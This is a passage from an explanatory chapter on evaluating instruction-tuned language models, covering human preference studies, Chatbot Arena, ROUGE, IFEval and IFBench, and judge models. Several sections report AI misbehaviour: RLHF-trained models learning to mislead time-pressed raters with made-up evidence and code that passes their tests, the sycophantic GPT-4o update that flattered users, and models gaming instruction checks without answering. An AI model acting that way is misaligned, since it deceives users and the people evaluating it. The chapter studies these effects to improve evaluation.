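The models tuned on conversations also did no better than their base models on MMLU or on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Training on more conversations improved neither these scores nor the human ratings.

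The models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA model also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily tuned version did so 81% of the time. This was close to the 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT. GPT-4 classified the tone as authoritative in 57% of the base model's answers and 98% of the tuned model's. In one example, an imitation model explained the difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT did. The explanation was completely wrong, but a crowdworker would need to know the subject to notice.

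The fall from 20 to 15 on Natural Questions is weaker evidence that tuning destroyed knowledge. The test requires an exact match with a short reference answer, so tuning may have lowered the score only by changing the form of the answers, as with InstructGPT's scores on DROP. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between the conversational style and the benchmarks. Some of the gains in the last column probably came from learning to answer briefly, since that training set had only 6,000 questions and could hardly have contained the answers to most of the test.

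Gudibande and colleagues' general verdict on imitation now looks too broad, because distillation did appear to add new reasoning in later experiments by Yue and colleagues. Gudibande and colleagues had tested fairly simple ways of collecting ordinary chat answers, and they acknowledged that other methods might work better. Their finding that people judged the models to be close to ChatGPT, while tests showed a large gap, does not depend on how well imitation can work.

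An evaluator can detect this problem by testing the base model, along with the two models in the preference study, on questions that have right answers. On their own, the imitation model's score of 15 and ChatGPT's 31 would show only that the imitation model was weaker. The base model's score of 20 shows that the tuning closed none of the gap on this test.

### Confidence and agreement

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied what influences a rater's overall score. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by four tuned models or taken from the original datasets.

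The researchers then used the marked errors to predict the overall scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered a score the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the supplied text lowered it much less. This may be because factual errors take effort to find and refusals are obvious, rather than because people care little about facts. The workers who marked errors also agreed much less about facts than about refusals.

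Asking about each kind of error separately helps only partly. To check that workers were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed them an output that the same model had written for a different prompt. Workers correctly gave it the lower score over 97% of the time, but they also marked it as containing more factual errors, even though changing the prompt doesn't make a text less true. Disliking an answer overall apparently made workers more likely to find other faults in it. The yes/no labels for individual errors in a preference study therefore partly measure the overall impression again.

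In a further experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write assertively or cautiously, and in complex or simple language. They also checked some of the outputs for errors themselves. Judged against these checks, crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers had found fewer.

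Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, but on its own this could mean that good answers strike people as assertive. The experiment with hidden instructions is better evidence that tone affects judgement, because the researchers controlled the tone. However, the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, although the researchers left refusals out of the main analysis. They also concede that their own error labels are not strictly unbiased.

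Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive than their quality justifies. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B Chat sounded more assertive than the other models. The models came from different developers and differed in many ways besides RLHF, so comparing the same model with and without RLHF would be a better test.

An evaluator can test whether tone affects raters' preferences by rewriting some of the answers more cautiously, without changing their claims, and having new raters judge them. A large change in the win rate would mean that raters were partly responding to how confident the answers sounded. Someone who knows the subject should also check the facts in a sample of answers without seeing the votes.

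Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, looked at the same problem in votes by real users. They took more than 5,000 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the two answers on 29 properties, such as length, friendliness and freedom from errors. For each property *i*, φᵢ is 1 if answer A does better, −1 if B does better and 0 if they are level. The model they fitted was

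P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ αᵢφᵢ)),

where αᵢ is the weight of the property. If A is better on one property and level on all the others, its chance of winning depends only on that property's weight. The table gives this chance for an answer with fewer errors of each kind, averaged over types of request.

| A has fewer errors that are | People prefer A | GPT-4-Turbo prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 49.0% | 50.1% |
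| Moderate | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Severe | 62.9% | 76.2% |

Voters hardly cared whether an answer avoided moderate errors, and they cared less than one might hope about severe ones. When a request expressed an opinion, supporting that opinion helped an answer more than any other property did. Voters also disliked answers that admitted the model's limits, especially when the request was unsafe. So a tuned model that has learned to say "I don't know" at the right moments could lose votes for it.

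The difference between people and GPT-4-Turbo is probably smaller than the table suggests. GPT-4-Turbo also labelled the errors, so the analysis could count only errors that it detected. It is likely to penalise those same errors when it judges answers. Four of the researchers checked its labels and agreed with about 85% of the errors it detected. Wrong labels would also make people look less sensitive to errors than they are. The preference for agreeable answers is harder to explain by these labelling problems.

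A well-liked style can raise a model's win rate only so much. In a small test on 80 requests, Li and colleagues instructed four tuned models to display the properties that judges liked most or least, and two of the researchers judged the responses. The most-liked properties raised a model's win rate by at most 3.75 points, or three of the 80 requests, while the least-liked properties lowered one model's win rate by 20 points. Competent tuned models may already have most of the style that people reward, so a base model with a plain prompt can lose more votes because of its style than a tuned model can gain by improving its own.

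A simple test for flattery is to send a model the same request twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions. If the model agrees with the user both times on a question of fact, at least one answer is wrong, even if each user would have liked the answer they got.

### Wrong answers that become more convincing

RLHF may favour answers containing errors that people overlook. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks where they could establish the right answer.

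In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, which they could check by running it on their own test cases. The raters were 35 people hired through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or students, and 10 university students with programming experience.

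Wen and colleagues compared models after SFT with the same models after RLHF, using 250 questions for each task, and did not tell raters which version had produced an output. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, they rewarded each program for passing its two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot had also relied on a few simple tests.

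| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' errors, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more outputs after RLHF, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so differences in accuracy don't affect it. In one reading condition, raters made mistakes 58.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

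Carelessness by the raters does not explain this. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes on answers from both before and after RLHF. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But after RLHF, the reading model made up more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote.

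But the training set-up had serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the passages to 482 tokens before giving them to the model. A check with GPT-4o found that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models never received the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

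They then repeated the version that used Arena votes, this time with full passages, a newer base model and written reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the shortened text was probably not the only cause of the original result.

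The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that judges in earlier work had not seen the whole passage either. They reply that those judges had other sources of information. Their objection seems right, because a developer who wanted correct answers would not deliberately hide the text needed to give them.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study and reran only one of the three conditions. The programming task has a milder form of the same problem, because the set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit could have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

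The original experiment is therefore good evidence that people under time pressure approve more wrong answers from a model trained to sound convincing, but poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model. The three-minute limit also affects how widely the result applies. Raters would have had to read more than 1,000 words a minute to get through 5,000 tokens, so they must have relied heavily on the model's argument. Wen and colleagues tested only two kinds of task and acknowledge that they did not test more or less capable raters.

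An evaluator can test for the effect by including questions with known answers in the preference study and reporting how often raters approve each model's wrong answers. Giving another group of raters unlimited time on the same questions shows how much the time limit matters. For open-ended requests, the evaluator can plant deliberately flawed answers, as Wu and Aji did in *Style Over Substance* to study both crowdworkers and experts.

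### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a tuned model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the update passed the company's tests.

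Before a release, OpenAI ran automatic tests of abilities and behaviour, safety tests, hands-on trials by experienced staff, and an A/B test that gave a small share of users the new version. The A/B test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The behaviour tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model.

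Some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but its launch checks did not test for it. The numbers were favourable, and the company released the model despite some testers' unease. It later called this the wrong decision.

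The A/B test used real users with their own requests, and in many respects it followed good practice for a preference study. However, it measured something close to a reward that the update had added to training, which was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the test as well. An evaluator should be wary of testing a model with the same kind of feedback used to train it.

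The timing of the ratings also mattered. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user who has just read enthusiastic support for a bad business plan may give the response a thumbs-up, then change their mind a month later. Asking the same people again later could reveal this, but few preference studies run long enough to do it.

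OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and invented facts as possible reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI made these commitments within days of the withdrawal, so they are not evidence of how well the new process worked.

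Asking the same question from opposite points of view would be a suitable launch test for such a model. The hands-on trials also suggest an easier precaution. Before a preference study begins, the evaluator can decide what to do if experienced testers dislike the winning model, so that a favourable score doesn't influence the decision.

### Chatbot Arena and style control

The best-known source of public preference votes is Chatbot Arena, renamed Arena in January 2026. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), visitors may continue the conversation with the two anonymous models before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and they learn the models' names only afterwards. The site chooses which models appear and changes how often it shows each as developers release and retire them.

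This hides the models' reputations from voters, but the site's operators know little about who is voting. Arena reports collecting about 53,000 votes from 19,000 IP addresses in its first three months, fewer than three per address. *Chatbot Arena* reports that the votes agree well with those of expert raters. This eases concerns about careless voting more than concerns about style, because experts may also like confident, well-organised answers.

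Arena ranks tuned models against one another, so a high rank does not show how much a model improved on its own base model. A developer could reach the same rank by tuning a strong base model lightly or a weaker one thoroughly. To measure the gain from tuning, an evaluator needs votes on both the tuned model and its base model, with the base model given a suitable prompt.

In 2024, users asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high, and why Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience suggested. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, responded by adding style to the Bradley–Terry model. With only answer length added, it becomes

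P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B + γz))),

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Here s_A and s_B are the models' scores, and γ measures how much voters favour longer answers. The fitting program estimates γ together with the scores. Dividing the length difference by the total length gives the same gap more weight when the answers are short. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives *z* = 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33.

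Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 1 and that models A and B are equally good, but A always writes twice as much as B. Then *z* is 0.33, and A wins about 58% of the votes. Without the length term, the fit would place A 58 Elo points above B. With the term, and with γ estimated from many other pairs, the length difference accounts for A's lead and both models get the same score.

The full version also includes differences in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. Length had by far the strongest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds to the correction.

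Style control removes the effect of anything that correlates with length, including useful content. Explaining each step can make an answer to a mathematics problem both longer and better, and the correction may then take away deserved credit. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem and propose experiments that vary length at random. The corrected ranking is therefore not a pure measure of substance, and the gap between corrected and uncorrected scores is best read as a sign of how far a ranking depends on style.

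The correction also adjusts only for the features included in it. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined individual contests and noted that GPT-4o-mini favoured lists and line breaks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused slightly too many requests. A length term might capture some of the effect of short refusals, but it cannot distinguish a refusal from a concise answer. An evaluator could report refusals separately or add them as another term.

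The same method works in a private study of a base model and its tuned version if the evaluator cuts off run-on text before counting tokens and the length difference varies between prompts. Without the cutoff, the correction treats a base model's failure to stop as a style. If the tuned model's answers are always about twice as long, the evaluator cannot separate the benefit of length from that of everything else tuning changed. In that case, asking both models for answers of a fixed length on some prompts would be more informative than a correction.

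Changes in voters' standards can also distort comparisons over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* uses public judgements of fixed model versions over time to argue that people's standards have risen. Voters compare two answers side by side, so rising standards should affect win rates less than they affect ratings or the share of "both are bad" votes. A rating study can detect such a shift by including an old, unchanged model in each new round.

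### Which models and votes reach a leaderboard

A public ranking can mislead even if every vote is sincere. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena let selected developers test many private versions of a model in parallel, without having to publish all of them. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon benefited most. Researchers at Cohere, a competing developer, co-wrote the paper, and Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

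Private testing can raise a score even when the versions tested are equally good. If a developer tests ten such versions and each measured score has a standard error of 10 Elo points, the highest score will be about 15 points above the true value on average. Fresh votes on the chosen version remove this error, but not the real advantage of choosing the version whose style voters like best.

The paper also found that developers of proprietary models received 61.4% of the data that Arena shared, and it estimates that training on such data can raise a model's rank considerably. This training may improve the model for everyone or only fit it to Arena's visitors. Evaluators can tell which by testing the model on prompts from another source, with raters who don't use Arena.

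The version of a model ranked on a leaderboard may not be the one customers can use. In the best-known example, Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 with an Arena score that belonged to an experimental chat version. The released version ranked much lower when Arena tested it. Anyone who cites a ranking should therefore check the exact model identifier and, where possible, repeat some comparisons with the released version.

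The order of the leading models can also depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing 2 of 57,477 votes from an Arena dataset changes the top model from GPT-4-1106-preview to GPT-4-0125-preview. GPT-4-0125-preview had lost both votes to much weaker models. It lost to Vicuna-13b on a question about making Python classes that others could install, and to a 7-billion-parameter model on a request for C++ projects to put on a student's CV.

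Such upsets have a large influence because the Bradley–Terry fit makes a model's expected wins equal its actual wins. Suppose the fit gave GPT-4-0125-preview a 95% chance of beating Vicuna-13b. Removing the loss takes away 0.95 expected wins and no actual wins, so GPT-4-0125-preview's score has to rise to make the two totals equal again. Removing an ordinary win takes away 0.95 expected wins and one actual win, so the score changes very little.

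The researchers searched for the votes whose removal would have the most effect. Deleting two votes at random would almost never have the same effect. The result shows that the two leading GPT-4 versions could not be separated using this dataset, and the table should have listed them as tied. It does not suggest that Vicuna-13b might belong near the top. An evaluator can run the same test on a private study by finding the fewest votes whose removal reverses the main result. If the answer is two or three, those votes should be rechecked, and the difference between the models should not be presented as a main finding.

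## Automatic scores for open-ended answers

A program can score thousands of open-ended answers in seconds and give the same scores every time, which no group of raters can do. But it can only apply rules written as code, and nobody has written such rules for what makes an answer good. Evaluators therefore score something simpler that they hope correlates with quality. This is often reasonable when comparing similar models, but much less so when comparing a base model with its tuned version.

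### Overlap with a reference answer

The oldest approach compares the model's answer with one that a person wrote. ROUGE, a family of measures designed for summaries, counts the words they share. For ROUGE-1, which counts single words,

precision = shared words / words in the answer,

recall = shared words / words in the reference,

ROUGE-1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Some evaluators report only the recall. Suppose the reference is "Plants make sugar from sunlight".

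| Answer | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants make sugar from moonlight | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0.8 |
| Leaves use light to build glucose | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0 |
| A correct 20-word explanation that contains the whole reference | 5/20 | 5/5 | 0.4 |

The false answer scores highest, while the accurate paraphrase scores zero. Matching longer sequences does not fix this, as ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of neighbouring words, still gives the moonlight answer 0.75.

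The last row matters most for a matched pair. Tuned models tend to add explanations, and each extra word lowers precision even if it is true and useful. A base model that goes on to write another question loses precision too. A difference in ROUGE between the two can therefore come mostly from a difference in length. The F1 score used for SQuAD and DROP is essentially the same calculation, so "Most were people aged 25 to 44" scores only 0.6 against the reference "25 to 44".

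*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) tested how well ROUGE follows human judgement on summaries of Reddit posts. When both summaries came from SFT models, raters preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. Agreement fell to about 50%, the level of chance, when both came from a model trained with RLHF. A reward model agreed with raters on 62% of the RLHF pairs.

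In another test of ROUGE, a 1.3-billion-parameter SFT model wrote up to 2,048 summaries of each post, a program kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, and raters compared it with the human-written reference. Choosing from more summaries did not consistently improve quality. Quality peaked early, at a much lower level than when a reward model did the selecting, and then declined. This result counts heavily against ROUGE because the program was choosing the summary that most closely matched the human-written one.

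Relying on ROUGE would also have led to the wrong conclusion about tuning. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, against 43% for an SFT model about ten times as large. Yet the RLHF models scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the SFT models when both always chose the most probable next token. At higher temperatures the order reversed, so an evaluator could have reported either result by changing the temperature.

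Reference summaries can be flawed. On a standard set of news articles, raters gave the reference summaries 5.54 out of 7 and the first three sentences of each article 6.23. Length explained part of the gap, but the opening sentences still scored slightly higher after a correction for it. Stiennon and colleagues read the 20 cases, out of 143, in which raters preferred the opening sentences by three points or more. Thirteen of the references left out a key point and ten contained information that was not in the article. The references were highlights from news sites, probably written for people who had already seen the headline. A model that reproduced them exactly would get a perfect ROUGE score despite these faults.

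Word overlap scores remain useful when a question has few correct answers, such as a name or a date, and they can show how much a summary copies from its source. For advice or a story, a low score mostly means that the model chose different words from the reference answer.

### Instructions that a program can check

A program can check some instructions in a request without a reference answer. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the IFEval benchmark, which uses 25 types of such instructions. A model may have to write at least 400 words, use a keyword three times, avoid commas, answer entirely in lowercase or end with an exact phrase. Each of the 541 prompts adds one or more of these instructions to an ordinary request. The researchers removed contradictory combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and varied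 the wording so that a model could not succeed by recognising a single phrasing.

A short program checks whether the reply followed each instruction. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all instructions followed, while prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction. If a reply follows two of three instructions, those two count toward instruction-level accuracy, but the prompt counts as failed. A model that followed each instruction 90% of the time, independently, would pass about 73% of prompts with three instructions.

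Strict scoring checks the reply exactly as written, so it can fail good replies. For example, if the model has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and puts the sentence in bold, a plain text match will miss it. Loose scoring therefore also checks edited copies of the reply. The possible edits are removing the asterisks that mark bold and italic text, removing the first line, and removing the last line. The possible combinations of these edits, including no edits, give 2³ = 8 versions, and the instruction counts as followed if any version passes.

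Loose scoring can instead pass responses that break an instruction. If the limit is 100 words and the model writes 108, including a 12-word introductory first line, the copy without that line passes even though the user received all 108 words. Zhou and colleagues recommend loose scoring only as a complement to strict scoring. In 2023, GPT-4's prompt-level accuracy was 76.9% under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring.

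Another reason to lead with the strict score for a matched pair is that the loose score was designed around the habits of assistants, which often open with "Sure, here it is" and close with "Hope it helps". Its edits can remove one line at each end of a response, but not the ten extra lines that a base model typically adds.

IFEval no longer separates strong models well. By mid-2025, many models scored above 80%, some with only 2 billion parameters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's 25 types of instruction, so they built a second benchmark, IFBench, by adding 58 new types to 300 unpublished user prompts. One type requires twice as many statements as questions, and another requires every *n*th word to be in French. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7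 Sonnet, scored below 50%, though OpenAI's o3 did better.

The IFBench paper concludes that most models had overfitted to IFEval. That is probably right, but the gap between the two scores overstates the overfitting, because IFBench's instructions were also chosen to be difficult. A model that had never seen either benchmark would presumably do worse on IFBench too. The paper's training experiments are stronger evidence. Models trained on one range of numbers (a limit of between 20 and 40 sentences, say) and tested on another (1 to 20) consistently did worse than models trained on the tested range, so the skill they had learned was rather narrow.

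The table shows results for several versions of Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter tuned model, and for a Qwen2.5 base model. "Constraint training" is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for passing the checks, and it was the only tuning the Qwen model received. AlpacaEval 2.0 is the win rate on open-ended requests, as judged by a language model.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GSM8K | MMLU |
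|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 76.2 | 65.9 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| Tülu 3, final | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO and constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base after constraint training | 87.8 | 53.7 | 1.1 | 15.3 | 59.4 |

These figures are from mid-2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models. According to Ai2, the institute that created IFBench, the testing company Artificial Analysis added the benchmark to its overall index of model ability in 2025. The company still lists IFBench in *All evaluations*, which is a better place than the original paper to find scores for current models.

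Small differences in IFEval or IFBench scores deserve little attention. Lambert reports that IFEval scores had a standard deviation of 0.88 points across repeated runs of the same model. The choice of prompts adds more uncertainty. The margin of error is about ±3.4 points for a model that scores 80% on IFEval's 541 prompts, and about ±5.6 points for one that scores 45% on IFBench's 300 prompts.

### What the checks leave out

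The model in the last row of the table beats the final Tülu 3 on both instruction tests but is nearly useless as an assistant. It wins about one comparison in a hundred and solves 15% of the GSM8K problems. Pyatkin and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the lack of any other tuning, but an evaluator who looked only at IFEval would rank this model above a competent chat model.

Constraint training also made Tülu 3 worse at answering. Its IFEval score rose by 11 points, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. In one example, an overtrained model was given a word problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices, with instructions to write at least 972 words, highlight six sections, use "interview" five times and include "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The model wrote those five words in bold, over and over, and a reply of this kind can pass every check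 without addressing the problem.

Adding a general reward model to the training, so that passing replies also had to be decent answers, brought the AlpacaEval score back to 31.6%. But the IFBench score fell to 30%, which erased most of the gain on unfamiliar instructions.

IFEval has the same flaw with less extreme replies. One of its prompts asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in fewer than 487 words. The program only counts the words, so any reply under the limit passes, even if it names the wrong person.

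A few simple rules catch the worst cases. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a version of the test in which a reply scores zero if it is incoherent, highly repetitive or in the wrong language, however many explicit instructions it follows. These rules would catch the flower-shop reply, but not factual errors or dull writing.

Other benchmarks are also meant to test content. *LIFT* (2026) compares several of them, including InFoBench and ComplexConstraints. InFoBench splits 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no requirements. For ComplexConstraints, experts wrote 10 to 40 criteria for each prompt. A simple program can't check most such criteria, so a person or a judge model has to apply them.

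### A base model's score depends on its prompt

Pyatkin and colleagues report no scores for base models before constraint training because, they say, those models have no chat template and so cannot be evaluated. This is a choice of set-up, since one can give a base model an IFEval prompt in a question-and-answer frame or after a few solved examples and run the same checks on its output. The resulting score, however, depends on the frame or examples as well as the model.

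Several ordinary prompting decisions interfere with particular instructions:

- Solved examples teach a length. Llama-2 7B wrote 200 words on average with the URIAL prompt, so it would probably fail many requests for 400.
- A repetition penalty makes it harder to use a keyword three times or to repeat the request word for word, which are both IFEval instructions.
- The stop rule changes the word count. Run-on text can turn a failure into a pass when the instruction sets a minimum, and a pass into a failure when it sets a maximum or a final phrase.
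- Examples that contain instructions from the test give the base model practice on it. Examples without any may lead it to ignore them.

To test whether the base model *can* follow such instructions, an evaluator should write examples that obey other kinds of instruction, turn off the repetition penalty, and fix the stop rule in advance.

A low IFEval score on bare requests is weak evidence that a base model lacks the skill of following constraints. The skill seems easy to bring out, so the model could score much higher under other conditions. After constraint training with no other tuning, the Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B base models scored about 88% on IFEval, close to the 92% and 89% of tuned models that also received constraint training. On IFBench, the former base models outscored the tuned ones, 54% to 45%. But they had been trained to reason before answering, with up to 10,240 tokens,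 while most of the other runs allowed 2,048, and the extra reasoning may explain their lead.

### Do ordinary benchmarks predict what people prefer?

If scores on tests such as MMLU predicted people's preferences, evaluators could skip open-ended answers. Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks*, tested whether they do, using Llama 2 Chat at 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. The study's 2,104 paid raters compared each model with GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single-turn and 2,081 multi-turn samples. At least three people judged each comparison on a scale from 1 to 7.

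The researchers averaged these judgements within 55 categories of request, such as coding or recommendations. They also ran the four models on 160 benchmarks, counting each subject in MMLU and each task in some other collections separately. Then they correlated the scores on each benchmark with the averages for each category.

Most correlations between benchmark scores and human scores were strongly positive. HellaSwag, ARC, TriviaQA and some MMLU subjects, including nutrition and sociology, were among the best predictors. But in safety, adversarial harmfulness and adversarial dishonesty, models with higher benchmark scores tended to get lower human scores. This may be because more capable models are easier to lead into bad behaviour, or because the tests are poor. Human scores for language help and open question answering had almost no correlation with most benchmarks. The result for open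 question answering is odd, because several of the benchmarks consist of such questions.

Each of these correlations is computed from four points, one average per model, so high values can easily arise by chance. If two sets of four scores are unrelated and normally distributed, their correlation is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so it exceeds 0.8 one time in ten. Among 8,800 pairs, many will therefore have high correlations. Schaeffer and colleagues also find that three underlying dimensions account for the whole pattern of correlations, but data from four models can never have more than three.

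Model size can explain why positive correlations are so common, while chance is unlikely to. The four models had similar training and differ mainly in their number of parameters. Larger models usually know more and also write better answers, so almost any two measures that improve with size will correlate, even if one does not directly affect the other. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading ability among children of different ages because both increase with age.

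The researchers then fitted a linear model to predict human scores from benchmark results, using three of the chat models, and tested it on the fourth. Most predictions were close, but they caution against drawing strong conclusions because the linear model had about 150 predictors and only three training examples. It would help to know how well the chat models' parameter counts alone predict the same scores.

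No base model took part, and adding one could change the picture completely. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Benchmark score | Win rate against a fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned, 7B | 45 | 30% |
| Tuned, 13B | 53 | 38% |
| Tuned, 34B | 60 | 45% |
| Tuned, 70B | 68 | 53% |
| Base, 70B, bare request | 69 | 10% |

Among the four tuned models, the correlation between benchmark score and win rate is exactly 1, and the line through them predicts a 54% win rate for the base model. Including the base model lowers the correlation to about −0.04. Tuning changed how the model responds to requests but barely changed its benchmark score.

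Benchmark scores and preference judgments can disagree. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, although it scored 23 points lower on HellaSwag. Constraint training changed Tülu 3's GSM8K and MMLU scores by less than 2.5 points but cut its AlpacaEval win rate by about a third, though a language model judged those comparisons.

### Two conclusions that seem to conflict

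In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues concluded that public datasets do not reflect how people use language models. They based this on the mix of requests from OpenAI's customers and on InstructGPT's clear wins over GPT-3 models fine-tuned on the FLAN and T0 datasets.

Schaeffer and colleagues compared models of different sizes with much the same tuning, whereas Ouyang and colleagues' comparison with FLAN and T0 varied the tuning at a fixed size. Benchmark scores can rise with general ability as models grow, yet fail to reflect most of the changes in answers that come from using different training examples.

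Another difference is that the 2022 result concerns training on benchmark tasks, while the 2025 result concerns using them for measurement. Vocabulary tests can be a fair guide to how well students write, even though practising only those tests would not teach a student to write an essay.

The 2022 comparison is more relevant to a matched pair, because both models have the same size and most of the same training. Four sizes of one chat model cannot show whether benchmarks predict the gain from tuning. That would take many pairs, preferably tuned by different methods. The evaluator would correlate the change in benchmark score within each pair with the tuned model's win rate over its own base model, which removes the effect of size.

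### Which score supports which claim

| Claim | Automatic score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a known short answer | Exact match, or word-overlap F1 | Several accepted wordings, and the same answer format for both models |
| A summary or translation stays close to a given text | ROUGE or BLEU | Similar lengths and fixed sampling settings; no claim about quality |
| The model keeps to limits on length, format or wording | Strict checks of the IFEval kind | New instructions as well as familiar ones, and a person reading a sample for sense |
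| Tuning improved instruction following by default | The same checks | A bare request for the base model, the chat template for the tuned one |
| A larger tuned model will probably please users more than a smaller one | Average over ordinary benchmarks | Same family and same tuning; safety tested separately |
| People prefer the tuned model to its base model | None of these | A preference study, or a judge model tested against one |

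## Using a language model as the judge

A judge model is a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a human rater. Unlike a word count or a format check, it can assess answers to requests that have no single right answer, and it costs far less than a preference study. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) sets out a procedure that many later benchmarks follow in some form.

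### The procedure

The evaluator gives the judge a request and two answers and asks which is better. Zheng and colleagues presented the answers as the work of two AI assistants and listed qualities to consider, such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. They asked for a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or tie, and told the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers.

Judges do not reliably ignore the order of the answers, even when instructed to, so the evaluator runs each comparison twice, once in each order. A model wins only if the judge prefers its answer both times, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie. The evaluator can instead run each comparison once in a random order, which works for an average over many prompts but leaves individual verdicts less reliable.

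A judge can also score one answer at a time, for example from 1 to 10. This saves a lot of computation when comparing many models, but it can miss small differences. Whichever form is used, people should judge a sample of the same answers to show how far the model's judgments can be trusted.

### MT-Bench and its agreement figures

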